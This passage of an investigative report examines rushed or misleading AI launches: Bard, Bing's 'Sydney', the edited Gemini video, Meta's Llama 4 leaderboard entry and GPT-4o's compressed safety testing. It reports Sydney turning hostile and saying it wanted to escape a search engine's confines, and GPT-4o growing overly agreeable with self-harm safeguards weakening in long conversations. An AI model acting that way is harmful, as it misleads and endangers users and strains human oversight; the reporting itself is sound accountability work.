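Gennai's reply also shows how useful the word "experiment" was to Google. According to Bloomberg's sources, Google's leaders had decided that the public might forgive a product's shortcomings if the company called it an experiment. The label also limited what reviewers could say. OpenAI had been just as modest about ChatGPT, but Google already knew how many people a chatbot could attract, which OpenAI had not known when it released ChatGPT.

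None of this shows that Google shortened the testing. The reviewers finished their evaluation, but the company's leaders did not accept their conclusion, so more time would not have helped. Other workers told Bloomberg that managers had instructed safety and ethics staff not to get in the way of the new AI tools, and two said that ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary for most products. Employees also said that fast development left too little time to study potential harms, but they were complaining about Google's AI products in general.

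Some people at Google thought the company had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors. An Associated Press review in Fortune (2023), written after Bard opened to the public, partly supports this view. The reviewer found Bard tamer than Bing's chatbot and saw none of the disturbing behaviour that had made Bing notorious the month before, but did not test whether Bard still gave dangerous advice about diving or flying.

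### Sydney

Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited number of users in February. Within days, some of them published conversations in which the chatbot became hostile or strangely emotional. The best known was with Kevin Roose of The New York Times. According to Fortune (2023), the chatbot wrote that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the confines of a search engine, that it loved Roose, and that he was unhappily married. Microsoft had used Sydney as an internal code name for several years. In another conversation, the chatbot compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler.

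This behaviour tended to appear in long conversations. Microsoft responded by limiting each conversation to five turns (one user message and one reply per turn), as Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported. Jacob Roach of Digital Trends wrote that the company then raised the limit slowly as it refined the model. Microsoft soon expanded access despite the problems, making the chatbot available on phones on 22 February, about two weeks after the launch event, according to Associated Press' *Despite strange A.I. behavior and major fixes Microsoft is bringing its Bing* (2023).

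Users of the new Bing did not know which model they were talking to until OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. Within minutes, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running on an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Has Been Using OpenAI's New GPT-4 For Five-Weeks* (2023). Some of the public had access to GPT-4 through Microsoft before OpenAI was ready to release it under its own name.

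The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft to move slowly in adding GPT-4 to Bing, because it might take a while to reduce inaccurate and strange responses (summarised in the Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*). If the report is accurate, Microsoft launched despite knowing about the type of problem that users later encountered. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to want Microsoft to wait, since Bing's chatbot competed with ChatGPT for users.

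### The earlier test in India

Microsoft had already tested a Bing chatbot on users in India in 2022. The news site Semafor found posts from some of them on a Microsoft forum. One user reported that the chatbot had called her "irrelevant and doomed". Another wrote that it should be "removed or fixed completely". The customer service representative who answered one of the posts did not seem to know which product it was about.

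Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive responsible for Bing, wrote in February 2023 that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team seemed to have missed some cases. Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature, based on earlier models, in India since late 2020, and that what it learned had helped shape the new Bing.

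It later emerged that the Indian tests had also included a version of GPT-4, which Microsoft put into Bing before the Deployment Safety Board it ran with OpenAI had evaluated it. According to Microsoft, the two companies set up the board's procedures in 2021 to review powerful models before their first release, and used them for GPT-4. Rosie Campbell, who joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked there on safety, testified about the missed review in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, as Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026) reported. She said that this model posed no great risk but that the precedent mattered. A company that skips the review of a fairly harmless model may find it easier to skip the review of a dangerous one.

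Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness (The Mendocino Voice, 2026), but other evidence supports her on this point. In *OpenAI #16*, the blogger thezvi quotes an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, which found that an OpenAI employee had asked board member Tasha McCauley whether she knew about "the breach" in India. McCauley had just left a long board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, recalled that the episode was "kind of completely ignored".

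Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw initially told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. The article also reports that OpenAI had advised against the test.

The skipped review is a clearer lapse than anything on record about Bard, because the two companies had agreed on a procedure and Microsoft did not follow it. But competition for attention doesn't explain it. The users did not know they were trying GPT-4, so the test could not have won Microsoft any publicity. The test was also probably not a response to ChatGPT, because Windows Central dated the Indian complaints to November 2022 and ChatGPT came out only on the last day of that month.

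### Two companies in a hurry

ChatGPT changed Google's plans more than Microsoft's, although both companies tried to answer it and draw attention away from each other on 6 to 8 February. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, decided in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT's release, that OpenAI's technology was ready, and he pushed every product team to adopt it. Microsoft also began breaking up one of its largest AI ethics teams before the release, that autumn. The few members who remained joined daily meetings with the Bing team, and Microsoft laid them off in March 2023. Natasha Crampton, who led the company's work on responsible AI, said that hundreds of other employees still worked on ethics.

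Microsoft's motive also seems to have been market position more than publicity. In March 2023, after the Bing launch, Sam Schillace, a technology executive at the company, wrote to colleagues that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term, and that the difference is sometimes "measured in weeks". He called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about problems the company could fix later. The email, quoted in the Times's report in Communications Today, came too late to influence the launch, but it describes the reasoning openly. Schillace was writing about winning lasting customers, and headlines matter to his argument only if they help do that.

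More testing would plausibly have caught some of the flaws. A fact-checker could have found the telescope error in minutes. Bing's hostile replies in long conversations were also easy to find, since ordinary users in India had come across them, and Microsoft reduced them within days by limiting the number of turns. With a few more weeks of red-teaming in long conversations, Microsoft would probably have set that limit before the launch.

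Google's employees had already found Bard's general tendency to state falsehoods, and further tests would have produced more examples without fixing it. Google could have waited for a better model or blocked risky subjects such as diving and aviation. Other harms are hard to test for before release. After the new Bing launched, Microsoft's ethics team worried that users might come to depend on the chatbot or believe it was human, and it could take months of ordinary use to learn how often that happens.

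Microsoft defended itself by arguing that some testing has to take place in public. "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," Yusuf Mehdi, a vice president, told Axios in February 2023 (quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*). He was partly right, because a large group of users will try things that no team of testers would think of. But Microsoft had already tested its chatbot on the public in India, and it failed to notice when users there described the problem.

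## The edited Gemini video and Llama 4's leaderboard entry

In December 2023, Google released an edited video of its new Gemini model, and in April 2025, Meta entered a special version of its new Llama 4 model on a popular leaderboard. Both misled the public by making the models look better than they were. Neither company is known to have shortened safety testing for these models, and Google waited two months after announcing its strongest Gemini model to release it.

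### How Google made the Gemini video

Google announced Gemini on 6 December 2023, ten months after Bard's awkward debut. It came in three sizes: Ultra, the most capable, then Pro, and Nano, which could run on a phone. A promotional video called "Hands-on with Gemini" appeared to show a person drawing and moving objects on a table while talking to Gemini, which answered aloud straight away. The video had 1.6 million views on YouTube when the BBC published *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*.

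No such conversation took place. Google told Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, that it had made the video "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text". The voice in the video was reading out prompts that people had written, as Olson put it in a passage quoted by Deseret News (2023). Her report and Google's own account together give these steps:

1. Google filmed a pair of hands performing various tasks.
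2. Staff took still frames from the footage.
3. They gave the frames to Gemini with typed prompts, some of which included hints or worked examples.
4. Gemini replied in text.
5. Google edited together successful replies, according to the trade magazine Assembly. It also shortened them, cut the waiting time and added the voices.

Google disclosed the shortened replies and reduced delay in a footnote, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged*. The footnote did not mention the typing or the still frames.

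Google did publish its method the same day, but in a post for developers. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023) described some of the prompts behind the video. In one example, staff showed Gemini photographs of a hand playing rock, paper, scissors. Given only the fist, Gemini described a person knocking on a wooden door. It named the game only after staff put the three pictures together and typed "Hint: it's a game."

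Staff gave more help with a trick involving a ball and three cups. They numbered the positions, showed Gemini two swaps with the correct answers written out, and then asked about a third. Chen acknowledged that Gemini would not always get this right, and that swapping two empty cups sometimes led to errors. For a geography game, staff wrote the rules and an example round. Gemini then produced a clue about kangaroos and judged where a finger was pointing on a map.

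Google denied fabricating anything in the video. Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, said every prompt and reply was genuine, according to The Express Tribune's *Google admits to staging Gemini AI demo video*. He said the video was meant to inspire developers. Sissie Hsiao, the vice president in charge of Bard, called it "completely real" at a conference covered by Fortune (2023).

In Google's defence, Gemini processes any video as a series of still frames, so giving it stills was less artificial than it sounds. But staff chose the frames that mattered and often told Gemini what to look for. An assistant watching live video would have to notice those moments without help and answer quickly enough to hold a conversation. The video was impressive because it appeared to show these abilities, which Google had not demonstrated.

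### The 90% score

Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), claimed record results for Gemini Ultra on 30 of 32 benchmarks. On one of the most prominent, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects called MMLU, Ultra scored 90.04%. The report compared this with an estimated 89.8% for human experts and a previous best of 86.4%, set by OpenAI's GPT-4. However, the two models were tested under different conditions.

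GPT-4 saw five solved examples before it answered. Ultra wrote out its reasoning 32 times for each question. If enough of those attempts agreed, their shared answer counted. If they did not, Ultra gave the single answer to which it assigned the highest probability, without any written reasoning. The report also contains scores for both models under the same conditions:

| Method on MMLU | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
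|---|---|---|
| 32 reasoned attempts | 90.04% | 87.29% |
| Five solved examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| One answer, no written reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% |

Ultra led under the method Google emphasised, but by 2.75 points instead of 3.64. GPT-4 led by 2.7 points with five solved examples, and the two were nearly level when each gave one answer. Ultra beat the human experts only with 32 attempts. The lower rows are probably closer to what people would have experienced, since an ordinary user asks a question once.

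Some of Ultra's other records were very narrow. It scored 53.2% against GPT-4's 52.9% on a set of competition mathematics problems, and 83.6% against 83.1% on a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. On school mathematics, the report's text gives the same technique for Ultra's 94.4% and the earlier best of 92%, but its table lists two different ones.

Google did publish the less flattering numbers, however. It ran GPT-4 through the 32-attempt method itself and printed the result. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it reported 87.8% for Ultra and 95.3% for GPT-4. A little extra training on web pages related to the test would have lifted Ultra to 96%, but Google's main table gave the score without it. Anyone who read the whole table could see how close the two models were, but most people would have heard only about the 90%.

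### Two months between Ultra's announcement and release

Outsiders could not check these scores in December because Google had not released Ultra. Google put Gemini Pro, the middle model, into Bard on the day of the announcement. It said Ultra still needed safety checks, including red-teaming by outside testers, and would follow early in 2024. The company released Ultra on 8 February, about nine weeks after the announcement, in a paid version of its chatbot.

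This gap matters more for safety than the video's editing does, though critics paid it little attention. Google got its publicity in December and kept the time it said it needed for testing. It had promised only "early next year", so it could have taken a few more weeks without missing its deadline. OpenAI likewise announced o3 months before releasing it.

It is unclear how much of the nine weeks Google spent on safety, since it was also still improving the model. An early announcement gives a company time for testing, but the company may still not act on the results, as happened with Bard. It also leaves the public with only the company's word for what the model can do until the model is released.

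### Two versions of Maverick

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on Saturday 5 April 2025. Both have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. Meta's launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick.

LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on public votes. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models and picks the better answer. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model converts these votes into scores. On the leaderboard's scale, a model with a lead of *d* points should win a share of votes equal to 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 17 points about 52%. Because the method accounts for the strength of each opponent, it can rank two models that have never been compared directly.

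According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), this leaderboard had become the standard way to compare chatbots by 2025 and held "enormous sway" over the media. A lab that wanted attention had good reason to aim for the top.

Maverick's score put it second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Willison reported this ranking in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, then corrected himself. He had missed the phrase about an experimental version, and the model in second place was not the one Meta had released. Willison is a programmer who writes about new models almost daily, so if he missed the phrase, most other readers probably did too.

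LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests behind the score. The experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). It fell from second place to fifth when LMArena applied "style control", a correction for length and formatting. LMArena then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April.

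A fall of 30 places exaggerates the difference in quality, since many models on the leaderboard have nearly equal scores. The Decoder pointed out that some older models ranked above widely used ones from Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* combines many benchmarks and placed the model 15th of 101 at its release, which is respectable but would not have produced the same headlines as second place on the leaderboard.

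In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was a version customised to please human voters, and promised to tighten its rules. Meta had not clearly broken the existing rules. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that they did not specifically forbid customised entries and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name.

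Meta was also accused of training Llama 4 on the questions used in benchmark tests. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, said this was "simply not true" and that "we would never do that". He attributed the models' uneven performance to outside services that had not finished setting them up. His denial is compatible with LMArena's findings, because a company can tune a chatbot to voters' tastes without training it on test questions.

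Problems with setup and scoring account for some of the early disappointment. The testing firm Artificial Analysis raised Scout's score on its index from 36 to 43 after it began accepting answers in a different format. But Scout also looked weak at handling long texts, even though Meta advertised that it could take in 10 million tokens, or units of text, at once. On Fiction.live's test of how well models understand long stories, Scout scored 15.6% at 120,000 tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%.

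### The 27 private variants

Weeks after the launch, Singh and colleagues reported that Meta had entered other unreleased models besides the experimental Maverick. LMArena allowed developers to test many variants in private and publish the score of only one. The researchers assembled records of 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected a random sample of contests from the first three months of 2025 to look for unreleased models under false names. They counted 27 such models from Meta, all in March, and 10 from Google. Another 16 Meta models on a separate leaderboard for images brought the company's total to 43.

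Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even when all the variants are equally good, because every score is partly luck. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 10 will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 50 about 2.2. How many points this adds depends on how widely the scores are spread, and the two sides disagree about that.

Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but their paper reports gains of about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 from 20, which are hard to reconcile. LMArena, now called Arena, replied that the researchers had chosen the spread among variants arbitrarily. It estimates that a developer that tests 50 variants gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage disappears as new votes come in. The two sides seem to disagree partly because the simulation allows the variants to differ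 in quality, while LMArena's estimate covers only luck.

The researchers also tried the method on the real leaderboard. They entered one model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference could easily be chance, as LMArena pointed out. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between, though their margins of error also overlap a little. The experiment shows that a second entry can move a model up several places, but two pairs are too few to show how large the typical gain is.

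LMArena's argument about luck does not settle the Llama 4 case. New votes will correct a lucky score, but not the score of a version designed to please voters, because voters will keep preferring it. LMArena regards such gains as real improvements and thinks it is good that testing helps labs find their best models. That is reasonable if the lab then releases the winning version, but Meta released a different one. LMArena also says it has published results only for publicly available models, which is hard to reconcile with its ranking of the experimental Maverick in second place.

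The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues concluded that only a few favoured companies knew they could test many variants, and found no such variants from academic labs. LMArena answered that its policy had been public since March 2024 and applied to every developer. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. The researchers disclosed this interest and said Cohere's private entries were part of their experiment. They wanted LMArena to publish every score and limit each developer to a fixed number of variants, for example three at a time. LMArena agreed only to mark a published score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in if the developer tests more than 10 variants at once.

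The study also has evidence that labs compete for the top place. A Gemini model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and Google regained the lead the next day with another version. Singh and colleagues consider it unlikely that Google could have done this without testing several variants at once. A lab with finished variants in reserve can respond to a rival overnight without cutting testing short, if it has already checked each one for safety.

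### What the leaderboard entry cost Meta

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged* quotes him as saying the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". But LeCun had played almost no part in Meta's language models since the first Llama, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He was also leaving to start a company based on a rival approach. His account is more credible because Meta itself later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores, according to Fortune (2026).

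LeCun added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. The damage to Meta's credibility persisted: when the company published strong scores for its next major model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, Fortune reminded readers of Llama 4 and made its praise conditional on independent tests. Meta was always likely to be found out, because anyone can compare an advertised model with a downloadable one, whereas a lab that shortens its safety testing runs less risk of discovery.

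### Safety testing of Llama 4

Meta's announcement of Llama 4 gives no dates or durations for its testing. It does describe a tool called GOAT, which imitates moderately skilled attackers over several messages so that human red-teamers can concentrate on newer kinds of attack. Al-Dahle said that Meta "dropped the models as soon as they were ready", which could mean that it had finished every test or only that the models worked. Whether Meta had finished testing matters more for Llama 4 than the same question does for Gemini, because Meta cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded.

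The contest for votes could have left less time for safety testing. Meta was still comparing variants in March, and the name of its experimental entry includes "03-26", apparently a date ten days before the launch. Choosing the final version that late leaves safety testers little time with it, unless they have tested all the candidates. But Meta has not said when it chose the version of Maverick it released, so this may not have happened. Visitors to the leaderboard also chatted with the unreleased private variants without knowing whose they were.

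In the same announcement, Meta previewed a much larger model called Behemoth, which it said beat GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics tests while still in training. As with Gemini Ultra, the early announcement let Meta get publicity before finishing the model. Meta never released Behemoth, and according to Glenn Lockwood's personal website, it abandoned the model because of poor performance. Dropping a disappointing model is better than rushing it out, but outsiders never got to test Meta's claims about Behemoth.

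## GPT-4o and the day before Google's conference, May 2024

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference, Google I/O. People familiar with the launch say that OpenAI chose the date to take attention from Google, and that safety staff had only about a week for their final tests. OpenAI acknowledges that the schedule was stressful, but denies that it cut corners and says that only its own readiness determined the date. This is probably the best-documented case of competition for attention shortening safety testing, although most of the evidence comes from anonymous sources.

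### The choice of 13 May

GPT-4o ("o" for "omni") can work with text, sound and images. It responds to speech in about a third of a second on average, roughly as fast as a person, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). Mira Murati, the company's chief technology officer, presented it in a live webcast that included spoken conversation and simultaneous translation.

Palazzolo and Huang commented on the timing immediately, writing in *OpenAI’s Impressive Engineering Feat with GPT-4o AKA ‘Her’* that OpenAI may have "steal[ed] some thunder" from Google's conference. Evidence about what OpenAI intended came later. According to Slashdot's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* (2024), The Wall Street Journal reported on 27 September 2024 that employees had complained of rushed launches and inadequate safety testing. Four days later, three Fortune reporters published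 a detailed account and said that several sources had independently confirmed parts of the Journal's timeline.

*Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, Fortune, 2024) says Google's plans largely dictated the deadline for GPT-4o. OpenAI knew that Google would introduce many AI features at I/O and preview a powerful model with similar abilities to GPT-4o. It wanted to draw attention away from those announcements and prevent a story that Google was pulling ahead, so it scheduled its own event for the day before. Google announces the date of its conference in advance, so OpenAI did not have to rely on a rumour, as it had with Anthropic's chatbot in 2022.

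This motive concerns news coverage and reputation more directly than those in all the earlier cases. Money was still a secondary factor, since the same article says OpenAI was under pressure to prove its technical leadership to potential investors.

### One week for the final tests

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, adopted in 2023, which calls for testing models for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe.

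In a July 2024 investigation, which the Sun Journal reprinted, three people told the Washington Post that members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry GPT-4o's tests to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Testers fitted the evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees. Before the tests began, OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party. One of the three said "We basically failed at the process" and that the company had planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

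Planning a party in advance does not prove that OpenAI would have ignored a bad result. Many employees expected the model to pass but were dismayed that the company treated its new procedure as an afterthought. Rosie Campbell had the same worry about the review Microsoft skipped in India.

A source familiar with the launch told Kahn and colleagues that safety teams had nine days and worked more than 20 hours a day to finish on time. The teams pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches at their request, over the objections of commercial teams, but this time she said the date could not change. The teams had not entirely finished or verified their tests when GPT-4o launched, but their preliminary assessment was that the model was safe to release.

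### OpenAI's replies

Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though it recognised that the launch "was stressful for our teams". She said OpenAI had run "extensive internal and external" tests to meet the voluntary commitments it had made to the White House in 2023. It had also held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and would allow more time for the process in future.

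A member of the preparedness team, who spoke to the Post anonymously, gave a more detailed defence. He said that a week was sufficient to complete the tests, though the timing had been "squeezed", and that the team had prepared for the problem:

- In April, he and company leaders, including Murati, agreed on a fallback plan. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.
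- A few weeks before the launch, the team began practice runs so that it could start testing as soon as the model arrived.
- It arranged for human evaluators in different cities to be ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.
- It warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyse the results.

He did not think the team had skimped on the tests, but he said its members told each other afterwards, "Let's not do it again."

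These preparations make the short window less alarming, because practice runs save time and the fallback plan meant that a bad result could still have changed which model the public got. The warning to the Safety Advisory Group is less reassuring, because a review has little value if the reviewers cannot study the results properly. The team may have run every test without having time to check the results, which could explain why the team member thought the tests were complete while Fortune's source thought they were unfinished.

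OpenAI had indirectly acknowledged the problem before the Post's investigation appeared. In a safety update on 21 May, eight days after the launch, it wrote that it would need to "introduce additional time for safety testing before major launches" (OpenAI, 2024).

When Fortune asked that autumn about the launch, OpenAI said only its safety and readiness processes determine its release dates. That is hard to reconcile with what its staff member said. If the date had depended on readiness, OpenAI could have postponed the launch after an alarming result and would not have needed to keep an older version in reserve.

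### Tests before and after the launch

On 13 May, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that produced only text. Testing of the voice features continued, and some outside evaluators started work only after the release.

| Work | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness tests | Tests throughout development and a final round lasting about a week | A later analysis of persuasion, which OpenAI considers flawed |
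| External red-teaming | From early March | Until late June, mostly on voice |
| Tests by METR and Apollo Research | None reported | Both tested the model |
| Voice features | Shown in the live webcast | A limited trial, with a wider release planned for the autumn |
| System card | | Published on 8 August |

The external red-teaming supports OpenAI's claim that it tested GPT-4o extensively. More than 100 people took part, and together they spoke 45 languages. Ten tested early checkpoints, 30 tested versions with some safeguards, and 65 tested more advanced versions. In the last phase, 65 used near-final candidates through the iPhone app. OpenAI had already put the total at more than 70 on 21 May, so most of the red-teamers had probably taken part by the launch on 13 May. They had about ten weeks before that date, far longer than the final round of preparedness tests.

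METR gave GPT-4o 86 tasks in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity, and found no significant increase in ability over GPT-4. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems might deceive their overseers, thought GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. Both results are reassuring, but neither could have influenced the decision to release the text version, because the testing was done afterwards.

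The extra time for voice was useful. During testing, OpenAI found rare cases in which the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice, and it built a detector that cuts off the conversation when this happens. It also trained the model to refuse more reliably when asked to identify a speaker, and correct refusals rose from 83% in an early version to 98% in the deployed one. The system card does not date these improvements, so some may have come before May.

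OpenAI's confusing communications led many users to expect voice immediately, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. The delay disappointed them but left more time for testing. Google had also delayed Gemini Ultra.

OpenAI could have done the same with the text version, showing it on 13 May and releasing it a few weeks later. The company would still have made headlines the day before Google's conference, though perhaps slightly smaller ones, and the safety team would not have had to finish in a week. None of the accounts explains why OpenAI did not do this. One possible reason is that a model people can try right away attracts more attention than a preview.

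### The disputed persuasion rating

OpenAI's framework rated a model's risk in each category as low, medium, high or critical, and barred the release of a model rated high until safeguards brought the rating down to medium. The system card rates GPT-4o as low for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy, and barely medium for persuasion. The highest rating counts as the model's overall rating, so GPT-4o was rated medium overall.

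OpenAI tested whether articles and chatbots produced with GPT-4o changed people's opinions on political topics more than articles by professional writers did. GPT-4o was more persuasive in three of 12 comparisons, but not overall. A separate study of the voice version surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states without competitive Senate races. The AI's audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as human recordings did, and its conversations 65% as much as conversations with a person. OpenAI rated the voice version as low risk.

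According to Fortune's source, a safety researcher found after the launch that GPT-4o seemed to exceed the company's threshold for persuasion and told colleagues that it might deserve a "high" rating. If so, OpenAI's own rules barred the model's release. OpenAI replied that the higher ratings came from a flaw in the method of the later tests and did not reflect the real risk, and that hundreds of millions of people had used the model safely.

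OpenAI may be right about the flaw, but Fortune's account of its reply does not identify the flaw. Safe use by millions is weak evidence on this point, because people misled by a chatbot may not realise it. The disagreement suggests that the team needed more time to check its results. With another week or two, it might have found the conflicting result and worked out which test was wrong before OpenAI released the model.

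OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, and some critics objected, Fortune reported.

### Would the testing have been rushed anyway?

The Post reported the most direct evidence about the testing, but not why OpenAI's leaders chose the date. The connection with Google comes from the autumn reports. Kahn and colleagues attribute it to more than one source, but the nine days, the appeal to Murati and the persuasion finding seem to come from a single person. Because all these sources are anonymous, some may also have spoken to the Post, which would make the accounts less independent than they look.

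However, the OpenAI preparedness team member agreed that the final tests took a week and that the timing was tight, and the company publicly promised more time. The main disputes are whether the tests were good enough and whether Google's conference caused the hurry.

OpenAI also hurried when no rival's event was involved. William Saunders, a research engineer, described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet launch dates. Critics often cite this remark about GPT-4o, but he had resigned in February 2024, three months before that launch. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model built for reasoning. A source told Kahn and colleagues that Sam Altman pushed for a quick release largely to impress investors, from whom OpenAI was trying to raise up to $7 billion. Staff who thought o1 was not ready lost the argument, and the team that normally makes a model safer and more helpful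 before launch was still working on it weeks later. Two members of the board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, said the o1 release had demonstrated rigorous evaluations.

GPT-4o might therefore have had a tight schedule whatever Google was doing. But an ordinary deadline could have slipped, since Murati had agreed to delays before and launching at the end of May instead of the middle would have earned nearly as much money. If the aim was to upstage Google on 14 May, the launch would have lost much of its purpose by the 20th. This would explain why she refused to change the date, and why the fallback plan was to change the model instead. Most plausibly, OpenAI was already inclined to hurry, and the wish to beat Google ruled out the delay that safety staff could sometimes get.

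It is less clear that OpenAI brought the launch forward. *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), a lawsuit over the suicide of a 24-year-old ChatGPT user, alleges that the company had scheduled GPT-4o for later in 2024 and that Altman moved it to 13 May when he learned of Google's plans. The complaint cites no source for this. It also alleges that Altman personally overruled the safety team, whereas Fortune's source said that Murati refused the extra time. The complaint quotes a tester who called the shortened testing "reckless", but the quotation comes from an April 2025 Financial Times report that was not about the GPT-4o launch. There is good evidence that OpenAI chose the date with Google in mind, but no good evidence that it abandoned a later one. Its internal schedules could settle the question.

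### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

Several families have sued OpenAI over deaths they link to GPT-4o. Tech Justice Law, which brings such cases, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into a week to beat Google's Gemini to market. Matthew and Maria Raine's 16-year-old son died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They first sued that August, and they make a similar claim about the launch in their *First Amended Complaint*.

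The Raines rely heavily on the Post's reporting in their account of the launch. They also write that the launch "triggered an immediate exodus" of safety researchers, which overstates the evidence. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left the day after the launch, but the Post reported that he had been absent since the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Jan Leike resigned days later and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but he was criticizing the company's conduct over several years.

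The complaint also infers, from the system card for the later model GPT-5, that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o's handling of harmful requests with one question at a time. On a test about instructions for self-harm, GPT-4o scored 100% with single questions but 73.5% in longer conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation goes on. It had reason to look for this problem before the launch, because Bing's chatbot had behaved worst in long conversations.

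Even so, the hurried week in May 2024 is unlikely to be the main cause of this flaw. The tests OpenAI squeezed into that week covered catastrophic risks and did not include self-harm. More time would not have helped if testers had used it to ask more single questions. OpenAI also changed GPT-4o repeatedly after the launch. According to the complaint in *Carrier v. OpenAI*, a reply from January 2025 appropriately encouraged the user to seek human connection, but later updates made the model more agreeable and more emotionally engaging. OpenAI withdrew one of those updates in April 2025, about a week after releasing it, because the model had become too agreeable. If the plaintiffs are right about what went wrong, the product's design and the testing of its later updates probably mattered more than the rush to launch before Google's conference.

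## The December releases of 2024 and 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI announced something every weekday for more than two weeks, ending with a preview of o3, a model the public could not use until the following April. In December 2025, it released GPT-5.2 ten days after Sam Altman declared a code red over Google's latest model. Journalists reported that OpenAI had released it earlier than planned, but the company disputes this. Some employees reportedly asked for more time to improve the model, not to test its safety.

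### OpenAI's "12 Days"

The 2024 campaign, "12 Days of OpenAI", ran on weekdays from 5 to 20 December, according to TechRepublic. Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025), in *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race*, called it "a cleverly marketed daily drumbeat of new product releases". The table shows OpenAI's own list of the twelve days alongside Google's main model launches.

| December 2024 | OpenAI | Google |
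|---|---|---|
| 5 | Full version of o1, a reasoning model; ChatGPT Pro, at $200 a month | |
| 6 | Research programme for customising models | Experimental model gemini-exp-1206 |
| 9 | Sora, a video generator | |
| 10 | Canvas, a writing and coding tool, for all users | |
| 11 | ChatGPT within Apple's AI features | Gemini 2.0 |
| 12 | Voice conversations with video; a Santa mode | |
| 13 | Projects, for organising chats | |
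| 16 | ChatGPT search for free users | Veo 2, a video generator |
| 17 | o1 for developers | |
| 18 | A telephone line to ChatGPT | |
| 19 | Connections to more apps | |
| 20 | Preview of o3 | Has by now released Flash Thinking, an experimental reasoning model |

The date of Google's experimental model is inferred from its name, which appears in Google's *The latest AI news we announced in December* (2024). Business Insider's *Google launches Gemini 2.0* (2024) and Meyer's *Google DeepMind’s new Veo 2 AI video generator trounces OpenAI’s Sora* (2024) give the dates of the next two launches.

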